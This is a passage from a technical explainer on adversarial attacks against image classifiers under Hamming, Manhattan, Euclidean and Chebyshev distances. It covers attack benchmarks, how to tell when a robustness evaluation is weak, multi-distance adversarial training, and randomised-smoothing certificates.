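For small changes to an image, a neural network's scores behave roughly like those of a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of fixed weights. The *gradient* lists how fast a score changes as each channel value rises. Carlini and Wagner tested this approximation by moving in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version. The score of the target label, the wrong label that the attack aims for, changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

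Most attacks therefore compute the gradient, take the step that would be best for a linear classifier, and move the result to the nearest image inside both the ball and the box, which is called *projection*. They repeat these steps many times because the gradient changes as the image changes.

| Distance | Best step | Return to the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | Move every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient | Cut each change back to the budget |
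| Euclidean | Move along the gradient | Shrink the whole perturbation to the allowed length |
| Manhattan | Move the values with the largest gradients as far as they can go | Reduce all changes by the same amount, and drop those that reach zero |
| Hamming | The count has no useful gradient | Keep the largest changes and undo the others |

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which would give the exact answer if the network were linear. Projected gradient descent takes shorter steps, so it can follow the network's curves. DeepFool, a Euclidean attack, treats the network as linear, calculates the nearest boundary with any other label, moves towards it and repeats.

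All these searches can get stuck at an image from which every short step gives a worse result, even though a smaller adversarial perturbation exists elsewhere. Restarting from several random images near the original reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Why the Hamming distance requires a search over subsets

If a pixel has already changed, changing it slightly more leaves the Hamming distance the same. A gradient-based attack therefore cannot use this distance to decide which changes to undo.

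For a linear classifier, the smallest set of inputs that changes the label is easy to find. Multiplying each weight by the distance its input can move gives the largest effect that input can have, which is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the example. Adding these effects from largest to smallest until the total exceeds the margin gives the smallest set. In a network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Two pixels may do nothing separately but change the label together, so a ranking of single pixels can miss the best set. Checking every set is infeasible, since there are about $7 \times 10^{59}$ ways to choose 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

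Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the fewest input values that must change to alter the label is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the number of input values grows, so attacks use approximate methods.

Papernot and colleagues start with no changed pixels and add the most promising ones. Carlini and Wagner instead start by letting a Euclidean attack change any pixel. They find the pixel whose change contributes least to the wrong label, permanently restore its original value, and run the attack again, repeating this until the attack fails. The remaining set of pixels is then hard to shrink further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

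The σ-zero attack replaces the count with a smooth formula that does have a useful gradient:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

An unchanged value adds 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The formula alone tends to produce tiny changes in every value, and each of them would add 1 to the true count. After each step, the attack therefore resets all changes below a cut-off to zero. It raises the cut-off while the network mislabels the image and lowers it when the network labels the image correctly again.

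### Three attacks from 2016

Carlini and Wagner designed one attack for each of three distances, and their results became a reference point for later work. Their Euclidean attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target label's score, or zero once the target label has the highest score. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label, and the attack searches for a suitable value. To respect the box constraint, it writes each channel value as $\tfrac12(\tanh u + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any number $u$, and searches over $u$.

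A direct search for the smallest Chebyshev distance worked badly. Only the largest change affects that distance, so the search kept switching between two nearly equal changes and made no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a limit and lowered the limit by a tenth whenever all the changes were below it.

The table shows the average change each attack needed. "Easiest" means the wrong label that needed the smallest change, and "random" means a wrong label chosen at random. For ImageNet, the "easiest" row comes from attacks in which any wrong label counted as success.

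| Images and target label | Hamming (pixels) | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 1.36 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet, easiest | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet, least likely label | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

The choice of target label affects some distances more than others. On ImageNet, targeting the least likely label instead of the easiest one multiplies the Hamming distance by 108, the Euclidean distance by 7 and the Chebyshev distance by only 2.5. The CIFAR-10 figures for the easiest label somewhat understate robustness, because images that the network already mislabelled count as a distance of zero.

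Earlier attacks had made networks look more robust than they were. With random targets on MNIST, two versions of the attack by Papernot and colleagues changed 45 and 56 pixels on average, about three times as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average Euclidean distance was 0.85, five times their 0.17. Their Chebyshev attack was less of an improvement on earlier work. Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones, but for the easiest CIFAR-10 labels, the older iterative gradient sign method needed a smaller change, 0.0078.

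Their most consequential result concerned *defensive distillation*, a training method that had reduced the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and divides the scores by a constant such as 100 during training. The division stops after training, so the scores become about 100 times larger. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

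Many attacks stopped there because they had no direction to follow, although adversarial examples were still nearby. The three new attacks worked on every image. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. This is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average Euclidean distance for random targets rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but that small increase is much less protection than a fall in attack success to 0.5% would suggest.

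### How ignoring the box weakened Manhattan attacks

Attacks for the Manhattan distance took longer to become reliable, largely because of the box constraint. The Chebyshev distance and the box both limit each value separately, so an attack can apply one limit after the other and still reach the nearest allowed image. A Manhattan budget limits the total change across all values, so the order in which an attack applies the budget and the box matters.

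In the four-input example, a Manhattan budget of 0.75 is just enough to reach the boundary. Suppose a step proposes lowering the first input by 1.2 and the second by 0.6. Older attacks applied the budget first, taking 0.525 off each change to leave 0.675 and 0.075, which add up to 0.75. They then applied the box, which cut 0.675 to 0.5. The final perturbation uses only 0.575 of the budget and lowers the score by 2.15, which is not enough to change the label.

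An exact projection applies both limits together. It takes only 0.35 off each change, leaving 0.85 and 0.25, and the box cuts 0.85 to 0.5. The changes now total 0.75 and lower the score by 2.5, so the attack reaches the boundary. Croce and Hein prove that the older procedure never ends up farther from the original than the exact one, and that under fairly weak conditions it ends up strictly closer. They also show that the exact projection takes essentially the same computing time.

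On CIFAR-10, the best step within the box for a budget of 12 changes only a few dozen values, which is too few for a search limited to about 100 steps.

Croce and Hein's attack, a Manhattan version of Auto-PGD (APGD), therefore begins by changing a fifth of all values at each step, or about 614 on CIFAR-10, and changes fewer as the search converges. One version spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball whose radius is three times the budget, where good solutions are easier to reach, and then shrinks the ball to the budget in two stages. Croce and Hein found that exact projection improved the older attacks slightly and the new one considerably. They conclude that earlier studies had overestimated robustness to Manhattan perturbations.

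### Current attacks for each distance

Attacks are hard to compare fairly because researchers usually test their own on different networks and with different amounts of computing. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image, it recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack's score measures how closely it matched these records over the whole range of perturbation budgets, and 100% means it matched them every time.

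| Distance | Best on CIFAR-10 (score) | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | σ-zero (98.4%), then FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| Manhattan | PDPGD (93.2%), then APGD (90.9%) | APGD |
| Euclidean | DDN and APGD (both 92.9%) | DDN |
| Chebyshev | APGD with target labels (97.6%), then plain APGD (97.5%) | APGD with target labels |

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) and the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) shrink the allowed change after a success and enlarge it after a failure. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) adjusts the balance between causing a wrong label and keeping the change small as it runs. The targeted version of APGD tries several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result.

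Nearly all the leading attacks ignore the gradient's length and use only its direction or the relative sizes of its entries. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. This fits what happened with distillation, since an attack whose steps depend on the gradient's length almost stops when the gradient is tiny.

The same attack can perform very differently in different software. With a Manhattan budget on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarts the search five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original Chebyshev version scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. To measure success during the search, the original uses the network's probabilities, while AdvLib uses differences between the network's class scores.

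The score compares an attack's changes with the smallest that any tested attack found, but smaller ones may exist. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that the attack comes within 2% of the smallest possible change. The ranking dates from 2024, and three of the benchmark's creators helped to develop σ-zero, which ranked clearly first for the Hamming distance.

Separate tests in the σ-zero paper compare σ-zero with more rival attacks and count changed channel values instead of pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist Chebyshev attacks, σ-zero fooled the network on 77.1% of images by changing at most 24 values. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, reached 72.5%, and the better of two versions of Sparse-PGD reached 66.4%. The gap between σ-zero and Sparse-PGD was larger on a robust ImageNet network with a limit of 100 values, where σ-zero reached 78.8% and Sparse-PGD 66.3%.

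Other attacks beat σ-zero only narrowly, and on few networks. One version of Sparse-PGD led by 55.9% to 55.7% on another CIFAR-10 network, and Sparse-RS led by 98.9% to 98.1% on a digit network. Cinà and colleagues also tested an attack that starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original. On an ordinary ImageNet network, it changed a median of 7 values and took 232 seconds per image, while σ-zero changed 5 values and took 1.2 seconds.

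*Sparse-PGD* (2024) is well suited to stickers and other changes with a fixed shape because it can search over groups of pixels as well as single ones. A tester can therefore limit the number of patches instead of the number of scattered pixels. Earlier attacks of this kind could create only one patch.

### Do Manhattan attacks need large changes?

Attacks limited by Manhattan distance usually make large changes to a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks succeed because of those large changes. They capped the change to each channel value, kept the total Manhattan budget the same, and ran three existing attacks under caps from 64/255 down to 2/255.

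The clearest result comes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. With a Manhattan budget of 20 and no cap, APGD fooled it on 89.4% of the images it had labelled correctly. With a cap of 4/255, the success rate fell only to 85.5%. (The study's main table gives 89.0% and 85.0% for the same setting.) In each of 18 combinations of ordinary networks and attacks, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the success rate measured without a cap.

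The cap spread the perturbations over more values, even when the total change allowed was the same. For each successful capped perturbation on the ResNet-50, the researchers reran APGD with the same total but no cap. The median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.0157 with it. The squared ratio of Manhattan to Euclidean distance, which roughly counts the values that changed substantially, was about 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

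So a successful Manhattan attack on an ordinary network doesn't need strong dots. The search method tends to produce them, but changes within the usual ImageNet Chebyshev budget of 4/255 often work as well. The perturbations are still sparse, since the 1,770 values are only about 1.2% of the 150,528 in the image. Their total of 20 is less than 1% of what that Chebyshev budget alone would allow.

The linear example helps explain when a cap makes little difference. If no input may change by more than 0.35, the inputs must fall by 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05 to reach the boundary, which raises the Manhattan distance from 0.75 to 1.1. If all four weights had been equal, spreading the change would not have increased the distance. Ordinary ImageNet networks may have many values with nearly equal influence. The budget of 20 may also have been more than most images needed, leaving room for the extra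 distance that spreading requires. Success rates at a fixed budget can't show which explanation is correct.

Networks trained to resist Chebyshev attacks behaved differently. On two of them, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap in the study. This makes sense because such training targets faint changes across the whole image, which leaves strong local changes more likely to work. SLIDE, an older Manhattan attack, seemed to tolerate a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet network of this kind, but this is weak evidence because even without a cap it fooled that network on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for APGD.

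The uncapped figures are also an unreliable baseline. On the transformer ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. On 700 images for the ResNet-50, running APGD five times instead of once raised its uncapped success from 88.7% to 92.4%. Shirian and colleagues ran SLIDE with its original inexact projection when there was no cap and with an exact projection when there was one, which favours the capped version.

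The measured loss of about four percentage points could therefore be too small or too large. The 85.5% figure is more certain because the attack found a perturbation within both limits for each of those images.

The study also shows that the cap has to apply during the search. When the researchers ran APGD without a cap on a CIFAR-10 network and then cut every change down to 16/255, it succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with about 92% when the cap applied at every step. For FMN, applying the cap at every step raised the success rate from 3.8% to about 92%. Cutting the changes afterwards, like the older box procedure, leaves part of the allowed total change unused, and the attack can't use it elsewhere in the image.

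### What a failed search shows

An attack can give only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label. If it finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.4, the smallest change is at most 0.4, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on the image. If it finds nothing within 0.4, the smallest change might still be 0.1, so a lower bound requires a certificate.

The upper bound can be far too high. On the CIFAR-10 network that σ-zero fooled in 77.1% of cases with 24 values, Cinà and colleagues measured the median number of channel values each attack had to change. The median was all 3,072 for SparseFool, 90 for the elastic-net attack, 26 for FMN and 11 for σ-zero. SparseFool and the elastic-net attack target the Manhattan distance, which partly explains their high counts. But a tester with only those two results would have thought the network many times more robust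 to sparse changes than it is.

Running several attacks on each image and keeping the smallest change found gives a tighter bound than one attack alone. With a Manhattan budget of 4, the combined attacks in AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 96.2% for APGD alone and 95.7% for FMN.

### Signs of a weak test

Published results often contain clues that the search was incomplete.

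| Sign | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget | An unlimited budget includes pictures of every other class | One attack in Foolbox succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images |
| A stricter limit gives a higher success rate | The looser limit allows all the same perturbations | ViT-B/16: 63.5% without a cap, 78.8% with one |
| More steps or restarts still raise the success rate | The search had not finished | ResNet-50: 88.7% after one run, 92.4% after five |
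| Random search beats an attack that uses gradients | Gradients should make the search easier | 72.5% for Sparse-RS, 38.2% for a Hamming version of projected gradient descent |
| The gradient is zero or almost zero | The attack has no direction to follow | Networks with defensive distillation |
| The attack applies a limit only after the search | It wastes part of the budget | FMN with a cap: 3.8% instead of about 92% |
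| The average distance leaves out failures | The hardest images disappear from the average | An average of 3.22 with 44% success looks better than 3.47 with 100% |
| The tester used only one implementation | Default settings and programming errors can weaken it | APGD with a Manhattan budget: 90.9% in the original code, about 26% in ART |

The misleading averages in the table come from Carlini and Wagner's comparison of ways to guide their Euclidean attack. Using the network's probabilities produced an adversarial example for only 44% of the digits, while using the scores from which those probabilities are computed worked for all of them. The better attack has the larger average because its average includes the digits on which the weaker one failed.

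A published success rate also means little without the number of passes through the network. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks make several passes per step, so two attacks with 1,000 steps each may require very different amounts of computation. They also found that many programs return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one fooled the network with a smaller change.

Carlini and Wagner recommend another check, which doesn't depend on the tested network's gradients. The tester attacks an ordinary network until that network assigns the wrong label with high confidence, then gives the resulting images to the network under test. Both networks often misclassify such images, which also defeated defensive distillation. If these images succeed within a perturbation limit at which direct attacks fail, the direct attacks were too weak.

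## Robustness under one distance and under several

A program that finds adversarial examples can also supply training data. In *adversarial training*, the program attacks each training image and adjusts the network until it labels the attacked version correctly. The network's weights θ then approximately solve

$$\min_\theta\;\text{average over }(x,y)\text{ of }\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

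where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network favours wrong labels. The inner maximum is an attack, usually a short run of projected gradient descent, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Someone has to choose a distance and a budget before training starts, and the network gets no direct practice on images outside that ball.

### An early warning from 2017

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a digit network this way with a Chebyshev limit of 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which favours a small Manhattan distance, to alter digits against three ordinary networks, then tested the altered digits on the robust network. The table gives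 results for 1,000 digits, counting any wrong label as a success, with distances averaged over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Success | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, small lead for the wrong label | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic net, larger lead | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

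These results don't contradict the network's claimed robustness, because all these changes are far larger than 0.3 in Chebyshev distance. But a Chebyshev limit of 0.3 allows a total change of up to 235 across a digit's 784 pixels, and the second attack needed only about a seventh of that total when it could concentrate the change in fewer pixels.

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but they judged this from example pictures and didn't ask anyone to label the digits. A total change of 34 is enough to turn 34 pixels from black to white, and Tramèr and colleagues turned digits into other digits by changing about 26 pixels. Some of the attacks counted as successes may therefore have produced digits that people would also read differently.

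Training with a larger Chebyshev budget didn't help. With budgets of 0.4 and above, the retrained network's accuracy fell to 11.35% in nearly every case, on altered and unaltered digits alike. That is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had evidently learned to answer "1" for every image. At 0.4 the training method was at fault, since the certified classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested did withstand that budget. From 0.5 upwards no method can succeed, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square.

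### The same networks under four distances

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images under three of the usual budgets. They ran AutoAttack and their own combination of attacks, and the table below uses whichever result was lower.

They give no robust accuracy at a fixed Hamming budget. The 20-pixel figures come from *Sparse-PGD*, which tested what appear to be four of the same networks on all 10,000 test images. This match is based on the networks' training methods, designs and, where both figures are known, accuracy on unaltered images.

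| Network (lead researcher) | Trained under | Hamming, 20 pixels | Manhattan 12 | Euclidean 0.5 | Chebyshev 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Chebyshev | 5.9% | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Rade | Euclidean | 7.2% | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang | Manhattan | 16.8% | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Zhong | Hamming | 61.7% | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Maini | Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev | not tested | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

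Wang's network does slightly better under the Euclidean budget than under the Chebyshev budget it was trained for, because a change spread evenly across the image can shift each value by only 2.3 brightness levels under the Euclidean budget, compared with 8 under the Chebyshev. The Manhattan budget allows changes to a few dozen values that are far larger than the Chebyshev budget permits, and under it the network fails on about nine images in ten.

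Zhong's network shows the reverse. During training, the attack could change up to 120 pixels by any amount, so the network learned to cope with large changes to individual pixels. It fails on every image when the attacker may shift all the values by 8 levels. It also fails under the Manhattan budget. Manhattan distance favours sparse changes, but an attacker can succeed under it without large changes to individual pixels, as Shirian and colleagues found on ordinary networks.

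These networks differ in size and training data, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the distance. Two ResNet-18 networks that Rade trained with the same general method allow a fairer comparison. Switching from Chebyshev to Euclidean training raised robust accuracy from 4.4% to 43.1% under Manhattan distance and from 65.3% to 77.1% under Euclidean distance, but lowered it from 57.4% to 44.0% under Chebyshev distance. Euclidean training therefore looks like the better choice for a tester who doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

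Networks trained under the same distance, and almost equally robust under it, can still differ widely under other distances. The ten ImageNet networks in the same study were all trained under Chebyshev distance. Two of them score almost the same at a Chebyshev budget of 4/255 (45.2% and 46.0%), but at a Manhattan budget of 40 one scores 8.1% and the other 36.0%. At a Euclidean budget of 3 they score 4.8% and 25.6%.

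*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports a steeper drop. A Euclidean-trained network kept 83.95% accuracy against Euclidean attacks but only 7.57% against Chebyshev attacks, while a Chebyshev-trained network kept 81.71% against Euclidean attacks and 58.39% against Chebyshev attacks. Chebyshev training does not always transfer better, because transfer depends on the attack budgets. If the Euclidean ball is small enough to fit mostly inside the Chebyshev ball, Chebyshev training covers most of the Euclidean ball, but Euclidean training leaves much of the Chebyshev ball uncovered.

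### How much one budget hides

Even under a single distance, testing at only one budget can give a misleading ranking of networks. Scionis and colleagues therefore plot robust accuracy against every budget from zero upwards. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, Wang's network is more than 11 percentage points more accurate than Maini's, but at larger budgets Maini's is more accurate. Over the range of Euclidean budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

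The index for a whole curve is the area under it divided by the area under a best-case curve, which takes the most robust network separately for each image. Under Euclidean distance, Maini's network scores 60.4 and Wang's 59.5. Under Hamming distance, Zhong's network scores 72.2, Maini's 64.6, Jiang's 63.4, Rade's Euclidean-trained one 50.1 and Wang's 36.3. Manhattan training evidently helps against sparse changes, even though it does not involve counting changed pixels.

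The index depends on which other networks are in the comparison, and it gives weight to large budgets at which the image may no longer show the same thing. A curve with the relevant budgets marked is more informative than a single point on it or the area under it.

### What the leaderboards cover

Croce and colleagues rank networks by their robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets and on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The newest networks in their tables date from 2024. These are the leaders:

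| Images | Distance and budget | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Chebyshev 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Chebyshev 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Chebyshev 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

There is no leaderboard for Manhattan or Hamming distance, and none for Euclidean distance on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The lack of a Manhattan leaderboard matters most, because the Chebyshev-trained networks in the previous comparison did badly under that distance. Someone who picks the top network from the Chebyshev leaderboard cannot tell from its ranking whether it has this weakness.

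Training data also affects these figures. The leading network under Chebyshev distance, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million extra synthetic images, according to RobustBench. A network trained with a better method but less data could rank well below it.

The same tables include changes not made by an attacker, such as blur and bad weather. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three Chebyshev-trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But averaged over many kinds of corruption, robust training tends to help. Of two networks with the same design and training method, the Euclidean-trained one scored 88.23% and the Chebyshev-trained one 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for a smaller ordinary network.

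### Why robustness to one distance can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data no training method can remove these conflicts. Their example has two equally common classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first input, $x_0$, is a strong clue to the label, equal to $y$ with probability $p_0$ and to $-y$ otherwise. The other inputs are a large number $d$ of very weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

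Suppose $p_0$ = 0.95, $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.02. A classifier can use either kind of clue:

| The classifier uses | No attack | After a Chebyshev change of 0.04 | After a Manhattan change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak clues | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A Manhattan change of 2 is just enough to turn $x_0$ from 1 into −1, but it barely affects the sum of the 10,000 weak clues, which averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100. A Chebyshev change of 0.04 is too small to reverse the sign of $x_0$, but it can lower every weak clue by 0.04, which moves the average sum from 200 to −200.

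No other way of combining the clues solves the problem. One attack lowers every weak clue by 0.04 on inputs from class +1. The strong clue is still +1 in 95% of cases, and the weak clues now average −0.02. A second attack reverses the strong clue on inputs from class −1, so that it is also +1 in 95% of cases, while the weak clues already average −0.02. The two attacks produce exactly the same distribution from opposite classes, so a classifier that is right on a share $s$ of the first group is wrong on a share $s$ of the second. An attacker who can choose either change can therefore make any classifier wrong at least half the time.

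The proof depends on the size of the budgets. If the Chebyshev budget were 0.01 instead of 0.04, an attack would lower the average sum only from 200 to 100, and the weak clues alone would still give the right answer about 84% of the time. The proof also assumes one strong clue and thousands of independent weak ones, and photographs don't have that structure. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that one exists for real photographs at the usual budgets.

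Tramèr and Boneh's experiments are consistent with some conflict between robustness under different distances. Networks they trained for several distances were less robust under each than networks trained for that distance alone. On images of digits, part of this drop in robustness came from the training itself. The gradients had become uninformative, so the attacks used in training failed to find the strongest changes, and the networks were never trained on them.

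*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examined such conflicts among 21 attacks. Each experiment took a CIFAR-10 network trained under Chebyshev distance, trained it for three more epochs (passes through the training images) on one attack, and compared its robustness before and after. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness against most semantic attacks, which change features such as colour or weather, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. Three extra epochs are a short trial, so these results are better evidence of how quickly a network loses robustness than of the best balance it could reach.

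### Training for several distances at once

The simplest methods attack each training image under every distance, then either average the resulting losses or keep only the attack with the highest loss. Both approaches take about three times as much computation as training for one distance.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) merges the Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev attacks into one. At each step, the merged attack computes the best move from the current image under each distance and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting perturbation can combine moves of different types, so it can reach images that three separate attacks would miss.

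*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning of Robust Classifiers* (Croce and Hein, 2022) presents a way to make a network robust under several distances with less computation. The method trains only under the two extremes, Manhattan and Chebyshev, because robustness to both tends to provide Euclidean robustness as well. It also starts from a network that is already robust under one distance, so three more epochs are enough on CIFAR-10. RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a penalty when the network gives different scores to versions of an image attacked under different distances. *S2O* (2026) combines RAMP with a penalty based on how the network's weights vary together, and reports the best results so far for all three distances at once.

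In the earlier table, Maini's network, trained jointly for three distances, has no glaring weakness under any of them. But Rade's network, trained under Euclidean distance alone, beats it under all three, and Jiang's Manhattan-trained network beats it under two and ties under the third. This shows that the distances used to train a network are a poor guide to the range of distances it is robust under. It isn't evidence against joint training itself, because Rade's and Jiang's networks come from later research and the comparison doesn't control for training data.

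The right measure of robustness under several distances at once is *union accuracy*, the share of images on which the network withstands the attacks under every distance. It can't exceed the lowest of the separate robust accuracies, and it can be much lower if the attacks succeed on different images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports results for 12 kinds of attack. The Chebyshev-trained network had an average accuracy of 61.67% over the 12 but withstood all of them on only 13.2% of images. For the Euclidean-trained network, the figures were 46.03% and 0.51%.

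*Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" differently, for the average of the Chebyshev and Euclidean accuracies. For Rade's Euclidean-trained network, that average would be 60.6%, but the network can classify at most 44.0% of images correctly under both attacks.

The budgets also need checking, because the ball for one distance may contain the ball for another. *S2O* reports union accuracy for two sets of budgets, one with Chebyshev 2/255, Euclidean 0.5 and Manhattan 12, and the other with 8/255, 1.5 and 12. In the first set, a Chebyshev change of 2/255 has a Euclidean distance of at most 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the Euclidean ball contains the Chebyshev ball and the test covers only two distances. In the second set, the Chebyshev ball reaches a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which exceeds the Euclidean budget of 1.5, so all three budgets matter.

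### Certificates from random noise

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds, but *randomised smoothing* gives lower bounds. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, uses the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. The lower bounds apply to this voting procedure, not to the network by itself.

For Euclidean distance, the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every channel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the vote can't change within the radius

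$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With only two labels, or if $p_B$ takes its largest possible value of $1-p_A$, this becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The two-label formula is easy to check for a network with a flat boundary at a distance $r$ from the image. A noisy copy stays on the same side of the boundary as the image with probability $p_A = \Phi(r/\sigma)$, so $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues show that a flat boundary is the worst case, because in no other network with the same $p_A$ can the vote change at a smaller distance.

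With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The program must estimate $p_A$ from a sample, which limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a report should state the confidence level.

Manhattan distance works better with uniform noise, which shifts every value by a random amount between −λ and λ. Moving the image by δ moves the cube of possible noisy copies, and the part of the old cube that falls outside the new one is at most a share $\lVert\delta\rVert_1/2\lambda$. No label's probability can change by more than that, so the vote is safe within a Manhattan radius of

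$$2\lambda\left(p_A - \tfrac12\right).$$

The certified Manhattan radius is never more than λ, the maximum noise added to a pixel value in either direction. A guarantee at the usual attack budget of 12 would therefore need noise of up to 12 in either direction, on values that run only from 0 to 1. For this reason, certified Manhattan budgets are usually much smaller than those used in attack tests.

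Under Hamming distance, the noise hides pixels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep $k$ randomly chosen pixels out of $n$ and hide the others before the network labels the image. An attacker who changes $r$ pixels affects only those copies that include at least one of them. The probability of this is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

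and the vote is safe if $p_A - \Delta$ is more than one half. If the program keeps 75 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, five changed pixels affect 32% of the copies, so $p_A$ must exceed 0.82. Ten changed pixels affect more than half of the copies, which rules out a guarantee even if every copy gets the same label. To certify 20 changed pixels, the network would have to recognise the picture from at most 34 pixels.

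### Why smoothing works poorly for Chebyshev distance

A certificate for one distance also implies something about the others, through the same inequalities that relate the distances themselves. For a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, these are the implied guarantees:

- **Chebyshev:** 0.5/√3,072 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255, because a larger shift of every value could exceed the Euclidean radius.
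- **Manhattan:** 0.5, because the Euclidean distance is never larger than the Manhattan distance.
- **Hamming:** nothing, because a single channel value can change by more than 0.5.

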